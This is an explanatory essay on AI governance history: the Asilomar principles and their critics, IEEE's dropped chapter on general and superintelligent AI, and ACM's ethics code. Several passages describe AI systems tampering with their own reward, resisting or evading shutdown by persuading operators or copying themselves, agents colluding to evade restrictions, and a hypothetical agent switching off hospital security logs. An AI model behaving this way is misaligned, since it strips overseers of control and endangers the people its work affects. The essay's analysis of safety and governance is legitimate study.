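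In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped the principles would provide material for vigorous discussion and "aspirational goals", and did not claim to have written rules. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, defended the vagueness of the term "beneficial intelligence" to Gizmodo. He hoped people would interpret it in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools rather than just making them stronger and faster. This defence is fair for a document meant to start a conversation but poor for a safety measure, since a developer who interprets "strict" loosely could cause the disaster that principle 22 is supposed to prevent.

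### Longtermism, the public and industry

Blue and Hogan made the most sweeping criticism. They argued that the process shut out the public, strengthened industry's control over AI governance, and promoted longtermism, which gives great moral weight to protecting people in the distant future.

Some of their facts are wrong. They wrote that over 1,000 people attended, but Conn lists 157. The error may come from a policy paper they cite by Bartosch and colleagues, which gave a figure of almost 1,000. The true number helps their argument, because a smaller meeting is more exclusive. They also named Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, among the absent scholars, but she appears in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another critic, spoke on a panel about law, and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a representative of Human Rights Watch were on another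 panel. The other scholars they named as absent, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are not on Conn's list.

The charge of longtermism is partly right. Nick Bostrom and other philosophers who care about the distant future attended, and Alexander's account suggests that the organisers wanted to make superintelligence a normal topic. But only five of the 23 principles are about longer-term issues, and the conference gave plenty of time to jobs and law. People who aren't longtermists can also worry about a catastrophe that could kill people alive today. Blue and Hogan's criticism of what the principles omit is stronger. None of the principles mentions discrimination, although researchers had already documented it in deployed systems.

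They were right about the public, who had no part in the drafting and could only sign the finished text. Aguirre told Gizmodo that the institute wanted to involve very diverse people but also to ground the process in AI developers' knowledge. Developers know more about how the systems work, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept.

Four of the seven members of the scientific organising committee were primarily academics, so Blue and Hogan overstated their case when they described the organisers as wealthy people and well-funded technology institutions, all with a financial interest in AI. But the voting rule gave companies more power than the committee's membership suggests. Conn's programme lists at least sixteen speakers and panelists who worked for technology companies, enough to block any principle if everyone listed voted. Nothing suggests that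 they voted together, and one of them was Crawford, who then worked at Microsoft. Still, a principle that seriously threatened the companies' business would have had little chance of passing. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, had warned in 2008 that scientists from public institutions needed to act before corporate scientists came to dominate a field, as they already did in AI by 2017.

### Signatures and the California resolutions

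People signed the principles quickly at first. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) recorded more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January. Soon afterwards Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. The total later reached 5,720, but most signatories were not researchers in the field.

In August 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles, with a Senate vote of 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215*. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this historic but conceded that the principles created no enforceable policies. The resolution only expressed support for them as "guiding values" and placed no burden on companies in the state, which probably explains why no senator voted against it.

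Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, expected the endorsement to reinforce California's competitive edge in AI. That expectation is somewhat at odds with the principle that developers should not cut corners in a race.

A second resolution, which the California State Assembly's committee analysis called virtually identical to the first, did worse in 2023. It passed the Assembly 74 to 0 but died in a Senate committee, according to CalMatters' *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The committee analysis noted that some AI researchers and company heads had just warned of extinction, and that the resolution did not specifically address that threat. Yet principle 21, which the resolution reproduced in full, mentions existential risks. If legislative staff could read the text and miss this, the wording was probably too mild to convey the danger some of its authors had in mind.

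### The principles in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 resolution cited 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others as signatories, a total of 5,720. The institute's page still showed the same total after September 2025, either because people had stopped signing or because the institute had stopped updating the count. The principles remained a reference point, and the institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems quoted principle 20.

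Principle 23 called for any superintelligence to be developed for everyone's benefit. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, as well as strong public support. More than 106,000 people signed. The drafters could ask for a ban because an open statement doesn't need approval from a room full of AI developers. The condition about public support also gave ordinary people a role they had lacked in 2017. In 2026 the institute published another set of principles, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, with a broader coalition. The declaration's first two headings are about keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentration of power.

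By 2026, principle 22 had begun to apply to ordinary work at AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had published research in June arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. It also argued that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow this acceleration in AI development if it kept compounding. David Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, told Fortune it would be "insane" to hand over control of self-improvement to a system that wasn't clearly aligned. Most people at Asilomar would have agreed with him in 2017, but they had not settled which control measures a company should use or who would check that it did.

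In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at the same Asilomar conference grounds to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog et al., 2026) sets out the resulting principles, which the conference's secretariat adopted in its own name.

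## What happened to IEEE's chapter on general and superintelligent AI?

IEEE published the chapter in two drafts, in 2016 and 2017, then left it out of the first edition of its guidelines in 2019. IEEE gave timing as the only reason, and the chapter does not seem to have come out since. It had far more technical advice on loss of control than the AAAI panel's report or the Asilomar principles, mostly because people who already worked on the problem wrote it. The same project led to a series of technical standards, which IEEE still promotes.

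### How IEEE drafted its guidelines

The guidelines, called *Ethically Aligned Design*, came from the IEEE Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems. Its founding team was at work by December 2015, according to Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, chaired the initiative, which followed the procedures of an IEEE Standards Association programme for developing ideas that may later become formal standards.

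Volunteers joined committees on subjects such as law, personal data and autonomous weapons, and each committee wrote a chapter. Each chapter listed "issues", problems stated in a sentence or so, and "candidate recommendations" for dealing with them. For example, one issue was that software developers use components they don't fully understand. The committee recommended that engineers assess the ethical risks of such components and reduce them where possible.

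The word "candidate" meant that nothing was final. The organisers warned in the first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) that members might not agree with everything in their own committee's chapter, and that the document was neither a standard nor an IEEE position. Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design*, an account by one committee's co-chair, describes a very demanding timetable, with most meetings held by phone and one gathering in The Hague at the end of August. The first version came out on 13 December 2016.

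IEEE then invited anyone to send comments by 6 March 2017, promised to publish them, and received more than 200 pages. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) collects further comments from participants in a Japanese workshop. The Japanese comments were useful because most of IEEE's hundred or so experts, as the organisers admitted, came from North America and Europe. The invitation let outsiders object while the text was still a draft, whereas the public could only sign the finished Asilomar principles. But commenters had no vote, and the committees decided which suggestions to use.

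### Who wrote the chapter

The chapter was called "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". In December 2016, IEEE listed six people on the chapter's committee, three of whom worked for organisations concerned with catastrophic risk.

Malo Bourgon, a co-chair, was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) told US senators that MIRI studies how to make "smarter-than-human AI systems safe". Richard Mallah, the other co-chair, directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute and also worked for the software company Cambridge Semantics. Carrick Flynn was a research assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

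The other members were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Bart Selman and Roman Yampolskiy, who both also appear in the history of the AAAI panel and the Asilomar principles. According to MIRI, Bourgon moderated a workshop on general AI and superintelligence at the initiative's first meeting (MIRI 2016) and another to revise a section of the guidelines (MIRI 2017).

Although the chapter was published under IEEE's name, its ideas came largely from a small group of researchers who had been writing about loss of control for years. The committee cited papers by Christiano, Yampolskiy and MIRI. Relying on this group made the chapter better informed than a committee of generalists could have made it, but it also meant that almost nobody on the committee was likely to challenge its premises. The AAAI panel had the opposite fault, since it assessed warnings about superintelligence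 without the people best known for making them.

People with similar concerns sat on other committees too. Three researchers from Cambridge University's centres on existential risk and the future of intelligence helped write the general principles, and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped fund the Puerto Rico meeting, joined the committee on building values into machines. But the general principles covered human rights, responsibility, transparency and misuse. Loss of control was discussed mostly in its own chapter, which took up seven of the eighty pages the committees wrote, compared with twelve each for autonomous weapons and personal data.

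### Dangerous goals and systems that resist correction

The committee's first issue was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable. Engineers often give a system an objective function, a numerical measure of success for it to maximise. If the measure leaves out something people care about, a powerful system may do far more harm than a weak one.

The committee took several examples of failure from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A system might take control of its own reward, as when a customer service program scored on ratings alters the ratings database. It might meet conditions unlike those it learned from, as when a car trained on dry roads reaches ice. Or it might do something disastrous during trial and error, as when a program learning to run a power grid cuts off a hospital.

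The committee also cited arguments by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro that sufficiently capable systems would probably try to gain resources and preserve themselves, whatever their goals. A system built to win chess games can't win any after someone switches it off, so preventing that would serve its goal, even though nobody programmed it to value survival. An ordinary design mistake could therefore lead to loss of control. The argument assumes a system that pursues its goal persistently and plans well ahead, unlike a chess program that considers only the moves on the board. The committee accepted that designers could penalise such behaviour in a system's objective function.

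It recommended that research teams put significantly more effort into safety as capabilities grow. They should adopt a "safety mindset", modelled on the habit security experts have of asking how someone could make a system fail. The committee also set all AI research teams five goals:

- Contribute to research on known safety problems.
- Build tools that let operators understand a system's reasoning.
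- Create secure environments for testing, including ways to "box" a system, which means to cut it off from the outside world.
- Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar conditions or a sudden jump in their own abilities.
- Keep systems "corrigible".

A corrigible system helps its operators shut it down or modify it, or at least does not resist. This is almost the exact opposite of loss of control. It is also a stricter requirement than an off switch, because a system with an off switch might still persuade its operators never to use it, or might copy itself to another computer before they did. The committee cited early research on corrigibility but did not claim that anyone knew how to achieve it.

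### Safety from the start

The second issue was that adding safety to a highly capable system later may be difficult. The committee compared two ways of making an intelligent system: designing it so that people understand every part, and improving it in many small steps by keeping whatever works, as natural selection did with brains. Brains are hard to understand, and re-engineering one so that people could trust it with unchecked power would be very difficult. The committee expected real AI systems to fall between the two.

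The large language models that followed are much closer to brains than to fully understood designs. Developers train them with gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers in small steps to reduce errors, and nobody chooses most of those numbers by hand. The committee's concern therefore applies quite strongly to them.

It supported the point with an example from programming. The designers of the C language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. This saved memory and looked elegant, but it left C programs open to buffer overflow attacks, in which too much text spills into neighbouring memory. Decades later, when the committee wrote, such attacks were still among the most common and damaging.

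The analogy is good evidence that early choices can be hard to reverse. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, because a company can train a new model from scratch in months, while nobody can rewrite all the world's C programs. But the committee cared about methods, and a company that had spent years on one training method would still find it hard to switch.

The chapter recommended making systems "safe by design", so that boxes, monitors and other restraints would be unnecessary if everything went to plan. It also recommended that teams still use these restraints as a backup. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators is not safe by design if only its restraints prevent it from doing so. This matters because a more capable successor might get round the same restraints.

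### Review boards and openness

The third issue was that researchers would face increasingly complex ethical and safety problems, including whether some AI systems might deserve moral consideration. The committee noted that researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work, and recommended that organisations set up review boards of impartial experts for projects aimed at very capable AI.

A board would follow a project from the start. The organisation would decide in advance which events should trigger a special review, such as a system that greatly outperformed expectations, improved itself rapidly or resisted correction. Unlike a conference, a board could act before the research was finished and examine work that a company never meant to publish. But the committee did not specify whether a board could stop a project, or what would keep it impartial if the company appointed its members.

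The committee also wanted designs that would turn out well "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This is sensible, since nobody can be sure who will control a powerful system. But it is hard to reconcile with corrigibility, because a system that always obeys its operators will also obey bad ones.

The fourth issue was that AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The committee recommended that researchers share safety work openly across companies and countries, but it was less sure about sharing other results, since disclosing them might be dangerous. It also wanted institutions to let researchers tell the wider research community, without fear of retribution, when their own laboratory fell behind on safety. Finally, it adopted a norm for superintelligence from Bostrom that is nearly the same as principle 23, which the Asilomar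 conference agreed on a few weeks later.

The chapter is restrained and doesn't mention human extinction, though some of the people behind it thought everyone's lives might be at stake. An engineer could accept every recommendation without realising they were so worried. The committee wrote that AI could bring unprecedented prosperity, and that a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed" without a concerted effort.

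### What changed in version 2

The second version came out in December 2017 with five new chapters, after a year of discussion by about 250 people, according to Computerworld's *IEEE launches ethical design guide for AI developers*. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of that version puts the AGI chapter under "Future Technology Concerns", along with autonomous weapons, mixed reality (which blends real and virtual surroundings) and affective computing (machines that detect or imitate emotion).

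In the summary, the chapter's subject became "alleged" artificial general intelligence, and IEEE now wrote that the danger of unintended behaviour would increase "according to some theories". Both phrases distanced IEEE from the claim. But the editors may just have been wary of grand terms for machines, since they also wrote of the "alleged potential" of intelligent systems for autonomy.

The second version was bolder about alignment. In 2016 the committee wrote that some kinds of AI would be much easier than others to align with their operators' interests. The 2017 summary adds that some kinds of AGI probably could not be aligned at all, so developers should find out how different designs behave as they become more capable. If that is right, a company could spend years on a design and then have to abandon it. The second version kept the advice to make systems safe by design.

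### Too much fear, or too little force?

Artificial General Intelligence Inc., a company that wanted fewer limits on AGI research, thought the first version was alarmist. In *Artificial General Intelligence Inc's Response to IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design* (2017), the company objected that no publicly known AGI system could endanger anyone in the foreseeable future, and that IEEE's "umbrella thinking" produced only "hype and fear". It wanted ethical oversight to focus on particular products.

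The company was right about the systems of 2017, but the committee had not called those systems dangerous. It was advising teams whose systems were meant to become much more capable. The committee had also argued that safety is hard to add after a system is built. If so, oversight of finished products would come too late. The company did not address this argument.

The second version drew more than 70 submissions, including ones from Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and sixteen groups of students at the University of Virginia. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* prints them as received. Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources, did not dispute the chapter's reasoning but wanted an end to images of robots taking over, because she had learned from experience with environmental campaigns that fearmongering doesn't work.

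Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, thought the advice on safe design was fine in theory but too weak. He wrote that engineers often fail to follow such advice even for existing automated systems, because managers worry about schedules and costs. He wanted legal and economic measures that would make companies bear the cost of accidents. This is a strong objection to the whole chapter, which relied on research teams to restrain themselves. But his remedy would suit ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, and once liability is large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing it adds no deterrent.

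Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer, made a related complaint about the document as a whole. He listed industries that had regulated themselves badly, including banking and tobacco, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased third-party checks. The same worry applies to review boards appointed by the companies they review.

### The missing chapter

IEEE planned to finish the guidelines in 2019. A new organising committee would set criteria for a vote on each candidate recommendation, and those that passed would be called recommendations. The approved recommendations would still not be an official IEEE position.

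The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* appeared that year with eleven chapters, but without those on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (formerly called mixed reality). In the acknowledgements, the organisers thanked the three committees for their "ongoing work" and said they could not include the chapters "for timing reasons". The chapters could still appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had completed a review and IEEE had accepted them.

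No fuller explanation seems to be public. The committee may have been late, or reviewers may have objected, and the phrase "timing reasons" fits either. IEEE also dropped the chapter on autonomous weapons, a much less speculative subject, so it did not single out superintelligence. Bourgon and Mallah were still listed as the committee's chairs, and Mallah also sat on the initiative's executive committee, so the chapter had a supporter among the leaders.

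The omission still affected what IEEE told engineers. The introduction to the first edition lists warnings about privacy, discrimination, lost skills, economic harm and the security of critical infrastructure, followed by "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being". That last phrase could cover almost anything, and no reader would learn from it that a system might resist being shut down. The executive summary's closest advice to that warning is that governments and industry should identify decisions that people must never hand over to machines. The recommendations on corrigibility and review boards remained candidates.

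### The 7000 series of standards

The initiative also aimed to suggest new IEEE standards. The first project was P7000, a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. (The P marks a standard in development.) IEEE had approved two more projects by December 2016, and by the end of 2017 there were eleven, numbered P7000 to P7010. Anyone could join the groups that wrote the standards.

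Most of the eleven addressed near-term harms. Four dealt with data, including children's and employees' data, and others dealt with biased algorithms and systems that nudge people's behaviour. P7009, on fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, was the closest in subject to the missing chapter. A fail-safe system enters a harmless state when something goes wrong, such as a train that brakes automatically when it loses contact with its signals.

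Vlad pointed out in his comments that shutting a system down isn't always safe. An aircraft's flight system must keep working in some reduced form, because shutting down completely could cause a crash. The same might be true of an AI system that ran a hospital or a power grid, and people who came to depend on it could lose the practical ability to turn it off.

Fail-safe design would help with the committee's goal of graceful failure. It would help less with a system that works correctly but pursues the wrong objective, because no malfunction would trigger the safe state. P7001, on transparency, could help operators notice such a problem if they can understand what the system shows them. Vlad doubted that people always could, since they would use advanced AI precisely for problems too complex for them to solve.

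### IEEE's later work on advanced AI

IEEE has since relaunched the project as the Global Initiative 2.0, after decisions by its executive committee in 2023. IEEE now wants developers to build in a "Safety First Principle" from the start, which is similar to the missing chapter's advice on safe design. The initiative plans to explore new standards for generative AI, recruit "AI Safety Champions" and make the 7000 series better known. Its description singles out disinformation as a critical issue and does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

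In June 2025 IEEE approved an activity to develop ways of evaluating multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs act together (IEEE, 2025). Good tests could reveal dangers that tests of a single program would miss, such as two agents that each behave safely alone but help each other evade a restriction. In the same round of approvals, IEEE renewed an initiative on AI and wellbeing, replacing "Well-being" in its name with "Flourishing". IEEE's US branch also has a policy committee that works for effective federal laws and regulations on AI, according to IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees*.

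## What do ACM's ethics code and policy principles say about AI risk?

Under ACM's code of ethics, computing professionals should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should either keep reassessing the system or not deploy it. The code does not mention loss of control or superintelligence. Until 2023, ACM's policy committees wrote mainly about bias and unexplained decisions. That year, they warned that generative AI could cause "catastrophic harm" but gave no example of such harm.

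### The first revision since 1992

ACM adopted the previous version of its ethics code in 1992, when the web was new. Members often sent the Committee on Professional Ethics questions about applying it, and by 2016 many of these concerned AI, machine learning and robotics, according to Communications of the ACM's *Making a Positive Impact*. The ACM Council asked the committee to update the code. Don Gotterbarn, an emeritus professor at East Tennessee State University, chaired a task force of about 25 people. He said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the aim was to keep up with fast-moving fields such as cybersecurity and AI.

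The task force published its first draft in December 2016 and two more by January 2018. People could comment online or by email, and some took part in workshops. In the last round, which closed on 10 February 2018, ACM also surveyed its members about the individual principles. The Council adopted the code on 22 June, and ACM (2018) announced it the following month. Unlike the Asilomar principles of 2017, the code's clauses did not each need 90% support, so the drafters could keep passages that some members disliked.

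Many commenters wanted principles specific to AI or cybersecurity, but the task force refused to add them. It explained in Communications of the ACM that such principles were beyond the scope of a code for everyone in computing, and that people could work out their duties in AI from the general principles. For example, the duty to evaluate risks already required AI developers to analyse the possible effects of "self-mutating code". The task force also preferred to put advice on particular technologies in supporting materials, which are much easier to change than the code.

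The drafters later made a small concession. Their second and third drafts called for extraordinary care with "self-changing systems", but they changed this phrase to "machine learning systems" in the adopted code. The new wording covers more of the AI that people use, since many trained models stay the same after release. But the old wording was closer to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel had discussed and the final code does not allude to.

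Two other late changes made the code stricter. In the final code, professionals "must" report issues that might lead to major risk, rather than "should" as in the third draft. The clause on security also gained a sentence advising that when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system.

### What the clauses require

Principle 1.2 is "Avoid harm". ACM (2018) defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. Its examples include injury, the destruction of information, and damage to property or the environment. The second draft listed "unjustified death" first, but the final version omits it. This probably makes no practical difference, because the list is explicitly incomplete and unjustified death is clearly a harm.

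The principle requires professionals to consider everyone their decisions might affect, follow accepted best practices and carefully analyse a system's "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that arises from the whole system rather than from the design of any one part. If they cause harm by accident, they must undo or reduce it as far as possible. They must also report signs of danger, and may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. The duty to repair harm suits cases like a biased loan model, where a bank can correct the model and compensate the applicants. It cannot help after human extinction, so for catastrophic risks of that kind, professionals can only rely on the duties that apply beforehand.

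Principle 1.2 also permits deliberate harm if it is ethically justified. ACM illustrates this with a fictional web host that shelters criminals and ignores every request to stop. Security companies and government organisations write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the criminals' services. Although the worm might spread to other networks, ACM finds its purpose consistent with the code, as long as gentler methods have failed and the team limits the damage to others. If the code can allow a destructive worm, it contains very few absolute prohibitions.

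Principle 2.5 of ACM's ethics code bears most directly on AI. It requires "comprehensive and thorough evaluations of computer systems and their impacts" and calls for extraordinary care in identifying and mitigating the risks of machine learning systems. Under the principle, a system whose future risks can't be reliably predicted must be reassessed often while in use, "or it should not be deployed".

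The "or" allows a company to release a system with unpredictable dangers if it keeps checking the system. That is sensible for a program that recommends films, because its mistakes do little damage before someone notices them. But the principle applies the same rule to a system that could do something irreversible between checks, and I think it is a poor rule there.

ACM's main example of machine learning in the booklet is much milder. A fictional company makes software that blocks web pages unsuitable for children and learns from users' reports. Activists submit many false reports, and the software starts to block pages about gay marriage, vaccination and climate change. ACM concludes that the company should have protected the software better against misuse and must correct it. The harms are discrimination and the loss of useful information, and the company can repair them by retraining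 the model.

Principle 3.7 covers systems that become part of "the infrastructure of society", such as those used in commerce, government and healthcare. Leaders of the groups that develop these systems should ensure fair access, monitor how much society relies on them, and develop standards of care where none exist. "Leader" includes anyone with influence or managerial duties in a group, so a senior engineer would count.

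This principle could help with a gradual loss of control, because monitoring might reveal that people were becoming too dependent on a system. But it does not require leaders to limit that dependence or preserve a way to switch the system off. Principle 3.6, under which leaders should take care before withdrawing features that people still depend on, even weighs slightly against doing so. Such caution is sensible for an old payroll program but could be dangerous if an AI system has begun to misbehave.

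### An engineer and an unsafe agent

Suppose an engineer tests an AI agent that will maintain hospital computers. In 3 of 200 test runs, the agent switches off the security logs because they slow down its work. Her manager wants to release the agent next week.

Much of what she should do is clear. Principle 2.5 requires an objective evaluation, so she can't leave the three runs out of her report. Principle 1.3, on honesty, requires her to disclose the system's limitations and potential problems to the "appropriate parties", which surely include the hospitals. She should look for a way to prevent the behaviour. If her manager ignores the problem, principle 1.2 supports reporting it to his superiors, and perhaps outside the company, once she has assessed the facts carefully. Principle 2.6 makes her own ethical judgement the final guide in deciding whether to work on the release, so she may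 refuse.

Her manager also has duties under principle 3.4, which makes it unacceptable to set up a process that negligently violates the code. A release schedule that leaves no time to fix a known danger might well be such a process.

The code is much less helpful on the harder questions. Three runs in 200 is 1.5%, so an agent that did 1,000 jobs a day would switch off the logs about 15 times a day. Most engineers would find that unacceptable, but the code sets no threshold, so she would have to decide for herself whether once a year was acceptable. She also can't be sure that her tests have revealed the agent's worst behavior. If it did something far more dangerous once in every 10,000 runs, 200 tests would have only about a 2% chance of revealing it. Under the code, the company could then either reassess the agent frequently or hold it back.

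The code also doesn't identify an outside authority she could report to. Principle 1.7 lets her reveal confidential information that is evidence of a violation of the law, her employer's rules or the code, but only to "appropriate authorities". If no regulator is responsible for AI agents, she may have nobody to tell. The code doesn't address the argument she would probably hear from her manager, that a competitor will sell the hospitals something worse if their company waits. ACM could not save her job either. It regards retaliation against someone who reports a violation in good faith as inconsistent with the code, but it can discipline only individuals, not companies like her employer.

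### Is the code too vague?

During the drafting, many commenters wanted definitions of terms such as "harm" and "public good", and some found references to the public good "so vague as to be meaningless". *ACM Code of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, reports the task force's answer that a global code could name particular societies, try to list them all, drop the idea of society or use a broad term. The drafters thought only the last was practical. They had earlier argued that social values change and that skilled professionals should be able to interpret such terms themselves. The code was supposed to guide people's judgement, and Gotterbarn often repeated that it was not "an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

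The third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. The drafters gave a related reason for preferring "should". If a professional must follow two principles that conflict in a given situation, they argued, any action violates the code, even the right one.

This argument works well for duties to act, since an engineer may be unable to both keep a client's secret and warn the public. It works less well for prohibitions, because a person can usually obey any number of them by doing nothing. A rule such as "never deploy a system that has resisted shutdown in testing" would rarely force an engineer to break another rule, because the engineer could hold the system back. ACM could have included a few such rules without the problem the drafters described, although the rules might have become outdated as the technology changed.

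Relying on judgement also works best when competent people would judge a case the same way. Nearly every engineer would agree that a pacemaker should not stop at random, but engineers disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Two conscientious members could therefore apply principle 2.5 to the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either clearly violating it.

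Others thought the code tried to do too much. In *Keep the ACM Code of Ethics As It Is*, Simonelis wrote that ACM was a computing society, not a society of activists, lawyers or police officers. He thought the revision added nothing specific to computing and neglected security and hacking, which he considered probably the biggest ethical gap in the field. Two of the drafters, Catherine Flick and Keith Miller, replied that he had misread the code, and that computing professionals can help politicians and lawyers, who don't always understand complex systems. Simonelis was too harsh about security, since the draft he criticised had a new principle on it. But he had a point about expertise, because a programmer can measure how often a model fails but has no special training in deciding how much risk the public should bear.

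A column in Communications of the ACM made a more basic objection, that computing's crisis was about public policy, not ethics. Its example was cars, which regulation made safer and more efficient. This objection is especially strong for catastrophic risk, because a single careless developer might cause a disaster however well everyone else behaved.

### Complaints and sanctions

Expulsion was the only penalty in the 1992 code. ACM disciplined or expelled some members under it, but Gotterbarn told Xconomy that "it didn't happen a lot". The drafters wanted a wider range of penalties, and Gotterbarn said ACM would now prefer to talk to people and help them repair any harm. ACM could also put some pressure on organisations, for instance by not inviting a company back to a conference if it let an employee keep bullying people there.

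An individual can complain about any member of ACM or of its special interest groups, and the chair of the ethics committee can open a case without a complaint. Under the procedures ACM published in 2022, the chair could offer the member a way to put things right, or ACM could begin an inquiry. The inquiry involved interviews and documents, and ACM aimed to finish it within six months. A member who disputed the result could go before the full Council or, if the chair offered it, three Council members chosen at random. Whichever group heard the case had to decide whether a violation was more likely than not. ACM now has an Appeals Committee, and a sanctioned person has 30 days to submit an appeal with new material or other substantive information.

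No public case seems to involve an unsafe AI system. There could have been a private one, since ACM keeps cases confidential, but the procedures are poorly suited to such a case. The normal 180-day limit for complaints suits plagiarism or harassment better than a model whose dangers appear years after its release, although the chair can accept late complaints. The chair and ACM's chief executive can also decline a case already before a court or a government investigator, as a serious AI accident probably would be. It would also be hard to show that somebody failed to take "extraordinary care", because the field has no agreed standard of ordinary care.

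It is also unclear who should answer for a company's decision. In a 2022 column in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked how ACM should apply its ethics code to the officers and technical leaders of technology companies, and called for "difficult and nuanced conversations" about it. This matters for AI because the person who orders the release of a dangerous model may not have done any of the programming.

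### From biased algorithms to responsible ones

ACM's US and European policy committees have also written about AI, for governments and companies as well as individual professionals. Their early work was about bias. The US committee issued seven principles in January 2017 to address "potential harmful bias", according to ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias*. The European committee joined in that May, as ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) records.

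In a later submission to the US government, ACM (2022) lists the seven principles: awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Someone refused a loan by a computer could use them to demand an explanation, challenge the decision and find out where the data came from. None of the principles is about loss of control, mass-casualty misuse or when to withhold a system.

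The committees replaced this list with nine principles in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (lead authors Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) still emphasised discrimination, with examples including hiring, credit, healthcare and criminal justice. It also added privacy, security and carbon emissions.

The new statement went further on deployment, calling for designers to have the competence and authority to build a system, a scientific basis for its use, and acceptance from the people it affects. Baeza-Yates and Matthews wrote that nobody should deploy projects that lack a clear scientific basis, such as software that infers personality from a photograph of a face. An organisation that finds a problem should document how it will fix it and when to suspend or end the system's use. They also wanted independent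 checks on any system with a critical effect on life, and asked developers to remove terms of service that discourage outsiders from publishing test results.

Some of these recommendations would help against catastrophic risk, though the statement doesn't mention it. Independent testers might find that a model resists correction, and a company that had decided in advance when to shut a system down would be less tempted to delay. The statement also recommends that systems show how confident they are in each output and that people step in "when confidence is low". This would help less, because it would catch a medical program that reported low confidence in its diagnosis, but not one that pursued the wrong goal with high confidence.

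The US committee had already called for stronger action on facial recognition, pushing for a ban, according to Biometric Update's *ACM adds to its list of principles on responsible algorithmic systems*.

### Generative AI and the word "catastrophic"

In February 2023, ACM released a short policy paper on safer algorithmic systems, warning that algorithms in complex systems could threaten "opportunity, liberty, and even life itself" (ACM 2023). ACM accepted that perfect safety was impossible but said safer systems were achievable.

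The US and European committees used stronger language that June, in principles for generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content. In the introduction, reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023), they wrote that such systems had the potential to cause "significant or even catastrophic harm", and that existing ways of avoiding it probably would not be enough. Neither point was in the 2022 statement. But the concerns they listed included accuracy, disinformation, deception, ownership, bias, privacy, security and jobs. Security might cover a terrorist's use of AI to make a weapon, but the introduction does not mention weapons or systems that escape human control.

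The committees kept all nine principles from 2022, four of them in adapted form, and added four. The first of these covers limits of use, and the others cover ownership, control of personal data and the correction of errors. Interviewed for BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), Jeanna Matthews, who also worked on this statement, distinguished asking ChatGPT for a poem, or for smoother wording on a subject the user knows well enough to check, from certain high-risk uses that she and her co-authors wanted the United States to regulate. Regulating by use works when the danger comes from how a model is used, as in medical advice, but less well when it comes from what the model can do. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if its maker sells it as a writing assistant.

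A second policy paper that summer came closer to addressing the models themselves. It described large-scale risks to "individuals, society, and the planet" from the rush to sell generative AI, and called for a rapid, internationally coordinated response. It recommended regulation at every stage from design to deployment, with controls in proportion to the risk. A regulator with power over design could stop a dangerous system before anyone misused it, which neither the code nor a conference can do.

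ACM also sends comments to governments. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was writing a framework for managing AI risk, ACM urged it to consider the code of ethics and said developers should build AI systems to align with society's core values and minimise harm. In July 2023 the US committee sent the White House its views on national AI priorities. Medsker (2023), who chaired the committee, described it as "non-lobbying, and entirely apolitical", with a mission to help officials make technically informed decisions. That role may explain some of its caution about catastrophic risk. The committee can speak with authority about what a system does today, but forecasts of superintelligence would draw it into a dispute that its own members have not settled.

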